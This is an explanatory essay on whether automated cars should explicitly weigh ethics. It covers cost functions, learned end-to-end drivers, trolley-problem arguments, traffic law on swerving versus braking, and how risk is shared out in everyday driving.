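# Should a self-driving car explicitly weigh the ethics of its actions? The arguments, and the views of engineers and the public

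## How an automated car chooses a path, and what explicit ethical weighing means

An automated car is one whose software does all the driving, at least in some places and conditions. Engineers call these conditions, which include the roads, speeds and weather, the system's operational design domain. The best-known automated cars are robotaxis. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, had passed 200 million miles with no human driver by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Early that year, Tesla began carrying passengers around Austin, Texas, without a safety monitor on board.

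An automated car decides many times a second where to go next and how fast, and many of those choices change the chance that somebody gets hurt. If it moves left to give a cyclist more room, it gets closer to oncoming traffic. If it slows for a blind corner, its passengers arrive later. Human drivers make these choices by habit and seldom think of them as ethical, but the people who write or train a car's software have time to think about them beforehand. Philosophers, engineers and regulators therefore disagree about whether the software should explicitly weigh its effects on people, as moral considerations with stated priorities, or follow traffic law and general safety targets and leave moral theory out. Either approach is hard to judge without some idea of how the software gets from a camera image to a turn of the wheel.

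### From sensors to steering

For about two decades, most developers built driving software as a chain of separate modules, which is still the easiest way to see what any driving system has to do. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the standard form of this chain. The car collects raw data from cameras, radar, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), satellite positioning and instruments that track its own motion. The software matches these data against a map to locate the car. A perception module then identifies the drivable road and nearby objects, such as cyclists and vans, and estimates each object's position and speed. A prediction module forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds.

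Next, the path planner generates possible movements for the next few seconds and picks one. A movement includes the speed at each moment as well as the line along the road, so braking hard in lane and braking gently in lane are two different movements. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) describes the options as a continuous region between the edges of the road, from which the software draws individual candidates. Finally, a control module turns the chosen movement into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. The cycle then repeats, 36 times a second in Tesla's system.

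The early steps limit what the later ones can take into account. If perception labels an object "pedestrian", the planner can leave it more room than it would leave a traffic cone. No later step can act on a person's age if perception has no label for it. The planner also works with probabilities, because the sensors are imperfect and a person at the kerb might step out.

### The cost function

Given a set of candidate movements, a planner needs some way to rank them. The usual device is a cost function: a formula that scores each possible movement on matters such as risk, delay and comfort. The planner picks the lowest score. A bare version looks like this:

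cost = (a × risk) + (b × delay) + (c × discomfort)

Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected from it. The weights a, b and c determine how the car trades safety, time and comfort against each other. Only their ratios matter, because doubling all three doubles every score and leaves the ranking of paths unchanged. Doubling a alone makes the car more willing to give up time and comfort for safety.

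A planner can discard any movement that leaves the road, needs more grip than the tyres have or runs a red light, and score only the movements that remain. Engineers call a requirement enforced this way a hard constraint. Unlike a weighted consideration, it cannot be outweighed by a large enough amount of something else.

The weights a planner gives to delay and injury imply how much delay it treats as equal to one injury. Suppose an automated car approaches a van parked on a narrow street, and a pedestrian may be about to step out from behind it. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the chance of injuring someone while passing at normal speed is 2 in a million. Slowing down adds 3 seconds and cuts that chance to 0.5 in a million, a reduction of 1.5 in a million. Assume that comfort doesn't matter and all injuries are equally bad. A planner that is indifferent between the two speeds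 then treats about 2 million seconds of delay (3 ÷ 0.0000015), or 23 days, as equal to one injury.

The weight given to injury can change which speed the car chooses. Suppose each second of delay adds 1 point, each injury adds 2 million, and the car picks the speed with the lower score. Normal speed scores 4 (a risk of 2 in a million times 2 million). The slower speed also scores 4, with 3 points for the delay and 1 for the remaining risk. If the weight on injury is 1 million, the car keeps to normal speed, which scores 2 against 3.5 for the slower speed. If the weight is 5 million, the car slows down, because the slower speed scores 5.5 and normal speed scores 10.

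Nobody needs to have written "23 days per injury" anywhere. One engineer might have set the weight on delay so that the car would stop dawdling at junctions, and another might have set the weight on risk so that it kept a decent distance from parked vehicles. The price follows from the two numbers together. Nor is there an easy way to have no price. A car that would accept any delay whatever to remove any risk whatever would stay in the garage, and every planner that sometimes slows for safety and sometimes doesn't has a price somewhere in between. (A single choice gives only a bound on it. A car that slows at this van puts an injury at 23 days or more, and the choice leaves open how much more.)

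In this trade, the passengers and anyone stuck behind them bear the delay, while the pedestrian bears most of the risk. Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* places the real ethical question about automated cars here, in the objectives and values that engineers give the system. On that account, it would be absurd to hold the car to a moral duty not to kill, but reasonable to question the people who chose what it optimises.

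### Learned drivers

An engineer can read the weights in the cost function above. Many current systems instead use a learned driver, in which a neural network (a very large formula whose internal numbers come from training on examples) determines most of what the car does, in place of hand-written rules and weights. In the purest form, which the industry calls end-to-end, one network turns camera images into steering and acceleration, with no separate modules in between.

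Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two stages of training. In the first, imitation, developers collect recordings of people driving and adjust the network until its output matches what the drivers did. The trained network merges, yields and holds its lane much as a competent person would, but it also reproduces what the researchers call "human-style biases". It does badly in situations that are rare in the recordings, so developers add a second stage, reinforcement learning. In this stage, the network drives through difficult scenes, many of them simulated, and receives rewards for wider safety margins, smoother motion and fewer times when a human would have to step in.

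That second stage brings back something like a cost function, because someone has to decide how many points a near miss loses compared with a jerky stop. But that decision is now made during training, and it affects the finished network only indirectly. A learned driver approaching the parked van has no a or b to look up. Whether it slows depends on what drivers did near parked vans in the recordings and how the rewards later changed that behavior. Researchers could still estimate how much weight it gives to an injury by running it past thousands of simulated vans and counting the results, but they would be inferring that weight from its behavior.

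Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, regards this as an advantage. In a conference talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) gave the example of a large puddle in the car's lane. One rule is to avoid puddles, and another is to keep out of the oncoming lane. Which rule should take priority depends on whether a car is coming and whether the view is good enough to be sure that none is. Elluswamy called this a "tiny trolley problem" and argued that independent rules cannot settle it. In an October 2025 post, reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy wrote that robots pick up values "aligned with what humans value" when their training data come from people. He added that human values are incredibly difficult to codify and easier to learn from data.

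The puddle is a fair example of how awkward rules can be, but it is weaker evidence about values. Recordings show what drivers do, and many drivers pass parked vans too fast. Geisslinger and colleagues repeat an older objection that a machine learns from observation what is common, which may not be what is ethical. In a reply to the post, the blogger qwagrox worries that a network trained by imitation may have linked dark, shiny patches of road with steering away, and so might swerve just as readily for a sheet of black plastic. Reward training can correct some of this, but only towards the behaviour that is rewarded. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Rivian, an American carmaker that trains its own end-to-end system, aims that stage at safe, capable and smooth driving and makes no appeal to human values in general.

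The industry has not settled on one design. Among the large carmakers, Tesla moved earliest and furthest toward an end-to-end system. Version 12 of its driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network, and its robotaxis use the same approach. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Wayve and Waabi are also building end-to-end systems.

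Waymo's driving software is learned too, but it does not rely on one network alone. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. The model also produces an explicit list of objects and road features that other software can check. Waymo trains it partly in simulation, with rewards and penalties. On the road, a separate validation layer tests every path the model generates against physical limits and traffic law, and intervenes if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Another program, which Waymo calls the Critic, searches driving logs and simulations for poor driving. It covers safety, legal compliance, progress and comfort, much like the bare cost function above. Waymo does not give the rate at which it trades one against another.

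Other firms combine the two kinds differently. NVIDIA supplies the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, due on American roads by the end of 2026, with an end-to-end network and a parallel "classical" safety system. If the network's confidence drops, the classical system takes control. The CLA is not strictly an automated car, because its driver must keep watching the road, but NVIDIA offers the same paired design for fully driverless use. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier, argues against using a single network. Mobileye's *Compound AI* describes separate components for sensing, planning and acting. Its driving policy follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, a set of formal rules for things like safe following distance. Volkswagen's ID. Buzz robotaxi uses that policy, and Uber planned to start running it in Los Angeles in 2026, as Mobility Engineering Technology's *MOIA’s L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service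 Next Year* reported.

The leading robotaxis no longer make most of their choices with the textbook planner and its readable weights. They use written rules mainly to check what a neural network proposes. Anyone who wants to put a moral priority into a system like Tesla's would have to do it mostly through the training data and the rewards. In Waymo's and NVIDIA's designs, they could also put it in the layer that checks the network's proposals.

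### Explicit and implicit weighing

The terms for this difference come from the philosopher James Moor, who sorted machines into four kinds of "ethical agent" in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006). A later essay added examples. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose operation has good or bad consequences for people, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually as safety features. Examples include cash machines that pay out the right amount and aircraft systems that warn a pilot who is too near the ground. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult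 does.

In the terms of Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, every automated car is an ethical-impact agent, and one that brakes for pedestrians is at least an implicit ethical agent. The dispute is over whether cars should also weigh ethics explicitly. Moor thought that to stop at implicit agents was "to be content with too little" and that full ethical agents were too much to aim for.

For cars, the words "explicit" and "implicit" are more useful when applied to the weighing than to the whole machine. Weighing is explicit when the software contains a stated quantity, weight or rule that represents a moral consideration and affects how the car moves. It is implicit when the software's choices favour some people or interests over others, although no part of it was written to state a moral priority. The planner in the parked van example weighs implicitly, as does a network that learned its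 driving behaviour from recordings.

This definition of "explicit" is broader than Moor's. A car that uses a single number to make an injury to a cyclist count for more than the same injury to a passenger is weighing ethics explicitly, even if it could not resolve a conflict of principles. "Implicit" is also broader here, because Moor's implicit agents have their safety features by design, while the 23 days came about by accident. Moor allowed that a machine might become an explicit agent by training a neural network, but under the definitions here, a learned driving system with no stated moral weight counts as implicit however well it behaves.

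Two cars can therefore drive identically while one weighs explicitly and the other implicitly. Suppose the engineers behind the van example discussed how to weigh delay against injury, settled on 2 million seconds and recorded their reasons. The numbers in the software and the car's speed past the van would be the same as before, but a regulator, a passenger or a pedestrian's lawyer could now find the figure and challenge it. Moor similarly proposed testing an ethical machine by asking it to justify its decisions and seeing whether the justifications are persuasive. Elluswamy maintains that engineers can examine an end-to-end network too, by attaching probes to it and reading out its reasoning about a scene. That may well show why the car braked, but it is less clear that it would give a general figure for how much weight the network gives to an injury.

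### Three meanings of "weighing ethics"

People who argue about ethics in automated cars are often arguing about different things. The most famous is the crash dilemma, in which every available movement is expected to harm someone, but who is harmed depends on the movement. For example, a child runs out, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into a motorcyclist. Weighing ethics in this sense means choosing whom to harm. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* describes the hard cases as those in which the car cannot meet its obligations to its passengers and to all other road users at once.

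The model for such cases is the trolley problem, which the British philosopher Philippa Foot put forward in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram can stay on a track where it will kill five men, or steer onto another where it will kill one. The case raises the questions of whether the number of deaths should decide the choice and whether redirecting a danger onto someone is worse than letting it continue. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that driving is very different, because the tram has only two tracks and the deaths are certain, while a car has a continuous range of movements and only probabilities of harm.

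Weighing ethics can also mean distributing risk in ordinary driving, when there will almost certainly be no crash. A movement's risk distribution is how its total risk is divided among the passengers and other road users. The parked van is one example. Another is the choice of where to drive in a lane with a truck on one side and a cyclist on the other. Moving a few centimetres towards the cyclist shifts risk from the people in the car to a vulnerable road user, someone without a vehicle body around them. Each such choice matters very little, but a fleet makes an enormous number of them.

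In a third use of the phrase, the software follows fixed moral limits rather than weighing outcomes, and these limits rule out a movement whatever its score. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, for example, held in 2017 that a person's age must not be a basis for the decision. Software can apply such a limit as a hard constraint or by having no input for age. Limits are easy to explain afterwards, but Geisslinger and colleagues object that strict rules don't account for how likely the various outcomes are, that each unusual case needs a rule in advance, and that large numbers of rules come into conflict. The puddle example shows such a conflict on a small scale. If both rules are absolute, the car can only stop, and if one may yield, someone has to specify when. Some researchers therefore combine the two approaches, using a few firm prohibitions and a cost function to choose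 among the movements they allow.

Someone can support one of the three without supporting the others. For example, an engineer can refuse to rank pedestrians by age and think crash dilemmas are too rare to program for, but still want a written figure for how much room the car should leave a cyclist.

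## The argument that cars must weigh ethics, and the objections to it

The usual argument for weighing ethics in a car's software starts from crashes. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) asked how a highly automated car ought to crash when it cannot avoid a crash. Nobody seemed to have published research on the question before. Goodall, a transport researcher, argued that it is partly a moral question. The first three premises below come from that paper, which also touches on the fourth. The fifth usually goes unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

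1. Automated cars will sometimes crash, even when nothing in them is broken.
2. Before some of these crashes, the car's software can affect who gets hurt and how badly.
3. A choice that affects who gets hurt has a moral component.
4. The people who design the software make that choice in advance, with time to reflect.
5. People who have time to reflect on such a choice should make it openly and on moral grounds.

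Therefore, the designers of automated cars should decide openly, and on moral grounds, how the cars behave when a crash is coming.

Goodall values openness because carmakers have an incentive to protect their own customers first. If a carmaker built that preference into a neural network, outsiders might discover it only by studying long-term crash records.

This conclusion concerns designers and leaves open whether the car itself must contain moral weights or rules. Goodall found "no obvious way" to encode human morals in software. Software that literally followed a rule against letting people come to harm could never brake hard, because hard braking can give passengers whiplash. Software that minimised the cost of damage would steer towards the cheaper of two cars. If injury was likely, it would hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without, which would punish people for taking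 care.

### Whether a car will ever have the choice

Goodall gives an example of a crash that better sensors and software could not prevent. A self-driving car is waiting at a red light, boxed in by other cars, when a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Perfect sensors would detect the truck, but the car would have nowhere to go. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, because a collision follows whatever the machine does. A planner can check that its path never leads into such a state, but the check relies on predictions of what other people will do, which are sometimes wrong.

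The car at the red light has almost nothing to choose between, so the claim that software can affect who gets hurt needs a different example. Goodall adapts one from the writer Gary Marcus. An automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving no other vehicle. It can hit the bus head-on, which means a moderate crash for both. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash if the bus swings back and causes a severe one if it doesn't. Goodall suggests that the planner could score each path by adding up its possible outcomes:

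expected severity = sum of (severity of each outcome × probability of that outcome on this path)

This is the risk term of a cost function, with each step written out. Suppose a severe crash scores 100 and a moderate one, here the head-on crash, scores 40. Squeezing past is then the better choice if the bus has more than a 60% chance of swinging back. If designers score the head-on crash at 70, because the bus may be full, any chance over 30% is enough. The main technical difficulty is estimating the probabilities, while the main moral difficulty is setting the severity scores, since someone has to put deaths, injuries and vehicle damage on a single scale.

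The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that a car that cannot avoid a collision could still choose whom it hits. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) summarises his argument that a car slow enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to be in a dilemma, and a car fast enough to be in one is unlikely to have the control to decide. This objection is good where the danger comes from the car's own speed, but weaker where it comes from another vehicle. The car on the bridge might be moving slowly, with full control of its steering, when the bus crosses the line.

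Others accept that dilemmas can happen but think they are too rare to deserve much attention. In the roundtable *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues (2021) agreed that the trolley problem had drawn attention to the wrong things, a view many engineers share. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, pointed out that student drivers learn to slow down when they turn into a narrow street where something might appear too late to avoid. Skilled drivers recognise these "upstream decision points", where they can still avoid the dilemma.

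That is sound advice on where to spend engineering effort. But slowing down in the narrow street trades delay against risk, as in the parked van example. The choice now comes earlier and arises far more often. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* makes the general point that any manoeuvre in everyday traffic redistributes risk. So the attack on dilemmas strengthens the claim that software affects who gets hurt. For the crashes that still occur, Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, observe that the car will react in some way, whether someone programmed the reaction or it resulted from the general control set-up.

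### Uncertain outcomes and the trolley problem

Several writers have treated a self-driving car's crash as a real-life trolley problem. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, think the comparison is misleading. They describe a heavy truck that leaves its lane and heads for an automated car with five passengers. A head-on crash would kill all five. The car can save them only by swerving onto the pavement, where it would probably kill an elderly man walking there.

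That case resembles a trolley case but differs in who decides and what they know. Someone at a trolley switch decides alone, on the spot, and may consider almost nothing but the numbers, whereas groups of people decide a car's behaviour, plan far ahead and can consider anything they think relevant. Trolley cases also set aside blame and legal liability, which nobody who sells or licenses cars can do. The most important difference is that the outcomes in trolley cases are certain, as they are with Foot's tram. In the truck case, the car's software has no certain information about the truck's load, how slippery the road is, whether the truck driver will brake in the last half-second or whether the pedestrian will jump clear. Nyholm and Smids suggest that many people who would refuse to save the five if it meant certainly killing the pedestrian might accept a 1% chance of killing him.

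These differences are reasons not to copy verdicts from trolley cases into cars, but they don't undermine the claim that the choice has a moral component. Nyholm and Smids never use them that way, and they call the failure to program a response to such situations an "unacceptable omission". Uncertainty adds the moral question of what risks designers may impose on one person for another's sake.

Keeling goes further and defends trolley cases themselves, laying out four arguments against them and looking for the faulty premise in each. According to one, which Keeling calls the Not Going to Happen Argument, trolley cases are relevant to dilemmas in which harm is unavoidable, but automated cars will never face such dilemmas, so trolley cases are irrelevant to how cars should behave. Keeling grants for the sake of argument that cars will never face these dilemmas, but replies that the conclusion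 also needs the unstated premise that a kind of case matters to design only if cars will meet it on the road.

Keeling rejects this missing premise with an example from physics. No real gas is ideal, yet the ideal gas law describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many real gases. Trolley cases might isolate moral relations in the same way. In one of Keeling's cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car can brake, in which case the skid will kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the crowd. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks this requirement is plainly too demanding, and concludes that it also matters whether the car does the harm or merely allows it.

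The comparison with physics makes the method look somewhat stronger than it is. Chemists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal law, but nobody can measure how far a judgement about the motorcyclist carries over to a wet street with poor visibility. Still, Keeling needs only one clear case, even one that no car ever meets, to refute the claim that only total harm counts.

The Moral Difference Argument, in its simple form, says that trolley cases are irrelevant because real crashes involve further moral considerations, such as who caused the danger and what a manufacturer owes its passengers. Keeling accepts that real crashes involve these considerations but denies that this makes trolley cases irrelevant. If letting people die matters morally, it still matters when responsibility matters too. Nyholm and Smids press a stronger form of the argument, that reasoning about risks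 is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes.

Keeling answers with the standard model of decisions under risk. The car is unsure which of several possible states of the world is the real one. (The pedestrian will step out, or won't.) Each action leads to some outcome in each state, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how good or bad it is morally. The best action is the one with the highest expected utility:

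expected utility of an action = sum over possible states of (probability of the state × utility of the outcome in that state)

On this account, trolley cases help to set the utilities. The probabilities represent uncertainty, but multiplying by them is pointless until someone has set the utilities. Goodall's severity formula separates the two in the same way.

The model handles the 1% example better than Nyholm and Smids's objection might suggest. Suppose designers count killing a bystander as ten times as bad as letting a passenger die, and the five passengers will certainly die if the car stays in its lane. The expected harm of staying is then 5, and the expected harm of swerving is 10 multiplied by the pedestrian's chance of dying. The car swerves if that chance is below 50%, so it swerves at 1% (0.1 against 5) and stays in its lane if the pedestrian is certain to die (10 against 5).

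The model can't easily represent the idea that the wrong done by imposing a risk on someone may not shrink in proportion to the risk. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, borrows an example from Barbara Fried, a critic of trolley cases. A city that builds a sports stadium decides how much to spend on site safety, not whether to exchange a builder's life for entertainment, and the moral question is what risk to the builders is acceptable. Someone who thinks it matters that the pedestrian gains nothing from the car's journey would have to include that in Keeling's outcomes. Trolley cases offer little help because the harms in them are certain rather than risked.

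According to the Wrong Question Argument, which Keeling takes from Himmelreich, a solution needs broad acceptance in society, but people disagree about moral principles, so a solution built on those principles will not win acceptance. Society instead needs a fair way of combining people's values. Keeling agrees that a solution needs broad acceptance but disputes the rest. Most people accept laws against theft and murder, which rest partly on moral arguments. Acceptance is also not enough by itself, because a majority could favour something immoral, and that would be a reason to reject it. Keeling concedes that the problem has a "social choice element", which affects who should take part in the decision but does not remove its moral component.

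### When nobody writes the rule

The premise that designers choose in advance holds for a planner whose weights engineers set by hand. It holds less well for a learned driver, because engineers may never have decided what the car should do when a bus crosses the line. Heather Roff, writing for Brookings, points out that a learning car makes a long series of decisions rather than a single choice like the one at the trolley switch. To teach the car an answer to a trolley case, engineers would have to put it through versions of the case hundreds or thousands of times. They would also have to specify the right result beforehand, and philosophers disagree about what it is.

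The fourth argument Keeling examines, the Impossible Deliberation Argument, is similar. Its premises are that answers drawn from trolley cases are explicit rules and that cars run on networks without explicit rules. Its conclusion is that cars cannot reason in the way those answers require. Keeling concedes that the argument is "decisive" against algorithms that take a description of a crash and return the permitted actions. One such algorithm, from the philosopher Derek Leben, compares each person's chance of survival under each action and picks the action under which the worst-off person has the best chance. A real car may not know those chances, or even how many people are involved.

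Keeling responds by separating two things a moral theory can provide: a criterion of rightness, which explains what makes an action right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for deciding what to do. A utilitarian may believe that actions are right when they produce the most welfare, and still advise people to act from gratitude and kindness instead of calculating, because calculating would have worse results. Similarly, trolley cases can help designers work out what matters in a crash without giving the car a procedure to run. Keeling therefore rejects the premise that an answer to the moral question has to be a set of instructions for the car.

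Basl and Behrends (2020), in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine two programmers who must decide how much of a car's training data should consist of unavoidable crashes. One wants none, because such crashes are rare and training for them might make the car worse at ordinary driving, or even get it into more of them. The other wants half the data to be crashes, because it is so important that the car does the right thing in them. Suppose that both want to save as many lives as possible, and that the first programmer is right about the effects of training. Then, by that principle, they should leave the crashes out. The resulting car might, in a few strange cases, veer into five people instead of one, but it would still save more lives overall than a car trained on crashes.

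The example is hypothetical, and real training may not involve so sharp a trade-off. But it shows that programmers discussing a spreadsheet of training scenes can be having an ethical argument, even though the car contains no moral rule. Designers of trained driving systems still make choices in advance, but those choices affect how the car behaves in every situation and give the designers much less control over any particular crash.

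### What traffic law settles

Perhaps the designers need no moral grounds at all, because the law has already told them what to build. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, examines two of the most relevant texts. Jan Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote the article as a doctoral candidate at Hamburg University of Technology. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision but may ask a person to take over. In the face of an imminent collision, such a system may swerve only if three conditions hold:

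- the manoeuvre is at least as safe as braking, for the car's occupants and for other road users;
- it does not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path;
- it does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

Germany's 2021 autonomous driving act, which covers cars that need no driver to take over, requires them to have a system that avoids and reduces harm. If the car cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, the system must consider their importance and put human life first. If human life is at risk whatever the car does, the system may not weigh people by their personal characteristics.

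Together these rules settle quite a lot. Under the UN conditions, a car may not swerve to save its five passengers from the truck if it would be expected to hit the pedestrian on the pavement. The German act rules out preferring the young to the old. But neither text, as Hölzer describes them, explains how to compare a manoeuvre that is slightly safer for the people inside with one that is slightly safer for a cyclist. Designers must still answer that question and two others Hölzer raises: what moral significance probabilities have when a decision must be made before the outcome is known, and how to weigh injuries of different severity.

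Where the law does give an answer, the people who drafted it chose that answer. The condition against hitting a third party reflects a view about redirecting harm onto people who were not in danger. The drafters had even more time to reflect than a carmaker's engineers, so the argument applies to them as well.

### The case for always braking

A simpler proposal is that a car facing an unavoidable crash should brake as hard as it can and stay in its lane. Davnall gives the physical reasons. Braking and steering both use the tyres' limited grip. If a swerving car exceeds that limit, it skids, and a sliding tyre grips less than a rolling one. To avoid a skid, the car must brake less hard, so any collision happens at a higher speed.

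Small differences in speed greatly affect a pedestrian's risk of death. In one study that Davnall cites, the risk at 50 km/h was more than twice that at 40 km/h and more than five times that at 30 km/h. A car that skids may also spin and take the impact on its side. By Davnall's figures, a driver's risk of death in a 30 mph impact is 3% if the impact is from the front and 25% if it is from the side.

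Davnall also thinks the car would almost never have enough information to justify swerving. Someone may be standing behind the two people visible on the pavement, or a group of children in the road may leap back towards the kerb, into the path of the swerve. The car would have to establish that missing the people ahead outweighed the extra speed, the extra risk of a skid and the chance of hitting somebody it cannot detect.

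The argument assumes that every path ends in a collision and that no other moving vehicle is involved. If there is clear space to one side, steering can be better than braking, especially at high speed. Suppose the tyres can change a car's velocity by 8 metres per second every second, in any direction. From 36 km/h, the car needs about 6 metres to stop, but 10 metres to move 2 metres sideways and straighten up. From 108 km/h, it needs 56 metres to stop and only 30 to make the same sideways move. These are ideal figures that leave out reaction time. They fit Goodall's remark that at highway speeds a combination of braking and swerving often works better than braking alone. Davnall also calls the oncoming truck perhaps the hardest case, because stopping the car does little about the truck's momentum.

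Hölzer argues that braking must be the default response in crash scenarios. The article reviews a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who think that a car may swerve to save the larger group. Hölzer disagrees mainly because the results of swerving are uncertain, and holds that a car may legitimately swerve only if it can reliably estimate the added risk and show that it is acceptable. Other road users, including ones the car hasn't detected, may react unpredictably, and a car that leaves the road may meet unfamiliar surfaces, hit obstacles or roll over. Current systems also cannot reliably tell people's age or status, and cannot always count them. Hölzer interprets the UN regulation and the German act as supporting the same rule, since both aim to minimise harm, and swerving can be justified as reducing harm only if the car can foresee the result.

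Hölzer also objects on grounds of fairness. If a trolley-like situation did arise on the road, someone's unlawful behaviour would most likely have caused it, and he finds it questionable to weigh the lives of people who kept the rules against the lives of those who created the danger. His other objection is philosophical. Many people judge that it is acceptable to redirect a trolley towards one person but not to push someone in front of it, and decades of work have produced no agreed explanation of the difference. Judith Jarvis Thomson, the philosopher who made that puzzle famous, eventually gave up the view that a bystander may redirect the trolley. Hölzer suggests that designers could also stop treating redirection as an option.

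Finally, Hölzer argues that braking fits Paulo and Kirchmair's own principles. Their overarching principle is that regulation should reduce risk. They also want it to respect traffic rules, ignore personal characteristics, and limit active interference and deliberate killing. They want cars to save the greater number too, but braking fits this principle least well because it will sometimes leave a larger group in the car's path when a smaller one stands beside it. Hölzer relies on the priority they give to reducing risk, and on the judgement that braking reduces risk most because it adds no new, uncontrollable dangers.

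Such a default largely avoids weighing ethics in the car itself. A car that always brakes in its lane doesn't need to score the severity of hitting a bystander or count the people ahead. Its designers, however, have decided that the danger will fall on people already in the car's path rather than on people beside it. In the truck case, the default protects the pedestrian and leaves five passengers at risk. It also isn't perfectly even-handed. Hölzer notes that small people, such as children, are harder for sensors to detect, and a car brakes later for someone it detects later.

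Suppose that in 100 emergencies, swerving would save a life in 5 and, through misjudgement, kill someone in 10. A designer who simply counts lives will choose braking, knowing that the 5 who could have been saved will die. If better sensors cut the mistakes from 10 to 2, the same designer should let the car swerve. A second designer, who chose braking out of a belief that it is wrong to turn a danger onto a bystander, would keep braking as the default if swerving put bystanders at risk. Hölzer gives both kinds of reason. Those based on uncertainty hold, in Hölzer's words, only "until such uncertainties can be adequately managed", while those about responsibility and redirecting danger have no such limit. The default is therefore an ethical choice, made once for a whole class of cases, because the two designers would build the same car today but different cars later.

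### Ethical design and ethical computation

The objections do not refute the conclusion that designers must reason ethically, since most of the critics do so themselves. Davnall defends braking on the grounds that it prevents harm, Hölzer defends it partly on the basis of who created the danger, and Roff asks what values engineers should be maximising. They disagree with Goodall about which design choices matter and how useful trolley cases are in making them.

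A stronger conclusion would be that the car must compute ethical quantities while it drives. Kuipers leans towards this view in the discussion with Koopman and colleagues. Kuipers sees an automated car as a powerful technology, like nuclear power, whose developers need to think ethically about whether to deploy it. But Kuipers also sees it as an agent that builds its own model of the world and decides how to act, and wants developers to explain, before they deploy it, how it represents and uses ethical knowledge. Goodall also hoped that cars would come to compute ethics, in stages. The first cars would follow a few widely accepted rules, such as preferring injury to death and property damage to injury, and would "brake and evade" where the rules gave no answer. Later, a neural network would learn from human ratings of crashes, within limits still set by the rules, and eventually the car would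 explain its decisions in ordinary language.

The five premises don't show that a car must weigh ethics itself. That conclusion needs a sixth premise, that a car does better by comparing moral quantities on the spot than by following a policy its designers worked out beforehand. For crash dilemmas, we have little reason to believe this while cars cannot reliably count the people in front of them. Keeling's distinction explains why the missing premise is easy to overlook. A correct account of what makes a crash response right may also seem to be a good method for choosing one, but it can be a poor method in the half-second before impact.

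The stronger conclusion holds for cars that are allowed to do something other than brake. The UN condition requires a swerve to be at least as safe as braking, for occupants and for others, and a car can't meet it without some way of comparing the risks of each. If swerving is slightly worse for the passengers but much better for a cyclist, the comparison depends on how much added risk to the passengers is acceptable to reduce the risk to the cyclist. That is an ethical judgment, even if engineers call it something else.

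## Ordinary driving as a way of sharing out risk

An automated car can trade its passengers' safety against a cyclist's in ordinary driving as well as in emergencies. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) lists routine choices with this effect: where to sit in the lane, how much room to leave a pedestrian, whether that room should depend on how the pedestrian behaves, and how closely to follow the vehicle in front. Every car running the same software makes these choices the same way, so any imbalance in risk eventually leads to a difference in the number of crashes.

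Google patented one such choice in 2014. A car in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, and moves towards the small car. This probably makes the road safer overall, because a crash with the truck would be worse. But Goodall points out that, over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than people in small cars, and that nobody would have consented to this transfer of risk. The patent also allows the car to favour more vulnerable road users by leaving them extra room.

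A car also shares out risk when it chooses how fast to pass a crossing with a blocked view. Goodall cites two figures that the US Department of Transportation recommended in 2015: $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel time. At those values, preventing one death is worth about 700,000 hours, or 81 years, of travel time. If a designer used these figures to set the car's speed, slowing down for 3 seconds with one passenger on board would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of killing a pedestrian by more than about 1.2 in a billion. With four on board, the delay would cost four times as much, so the threshold would rise to about 4.7 in a billion. A full car could therefore pass the crossing faster than a nearly empty one, although it is no less dangerous to anyone who steps out.

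### The statistical trolley

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) make the general argument through a "statistical trolley" in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. As Geisslinger and colleagues restate it, automated cars implicitly decide who bears the greater risk, rather than deciding outright to sacrifice some people for others. When a car passes between a cyclist and a truck once, a collision is very unlikely. Over a million such passes, some collisions are unavoidable, and the car's usual position between the two affects who is involved.

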